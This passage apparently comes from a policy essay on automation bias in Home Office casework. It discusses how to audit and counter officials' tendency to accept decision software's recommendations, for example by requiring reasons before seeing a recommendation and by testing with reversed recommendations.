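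The lack of targets is only a partial answer, because an official with a pile of cases still saves time by accepting the software's recommendation. The same kind of incentive moved American contracting officials towards competitive bidding, but that was the result Congress wanted, whereas here the easier option is to let the software decide. To measure the effect, the Home Office would have to compare these officials with others who had to explain acceptances as well as rejections.

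Requiring officials to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well would remove the imbalance, and Caputo suggests this for the decisions with the highest stakes. Caputo would also look for officials who never overrule the system, or who approve its recommendations faster than anyone could read the files. But an official required to justify accepting a recommendation could paste in any reason the software supplied.

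A stricter rule would make officials write down a provisional decision and their reasons before they see the recommendation. The experiments in which judges wrote first give this limited support. The rule would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save, so an agency might apply it only to a random sample of cases. The letter could then tell the applicant what the system recommended and whether the official had reached the same view independently.

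An auditor could test these reasons by giving officials closed files with the recommendation reversed. Suppose one group of officials refuses 80 of 100 applications when the software recommends refusal, and another group refuses 45 of the same 100 when it recommends approval. The recommendation then changed the outcome in roughly 35 cases, whatever reasons the officials gave. The figure might be higher in daily work, because officials will probably read a file more carefully if they know it is a test.
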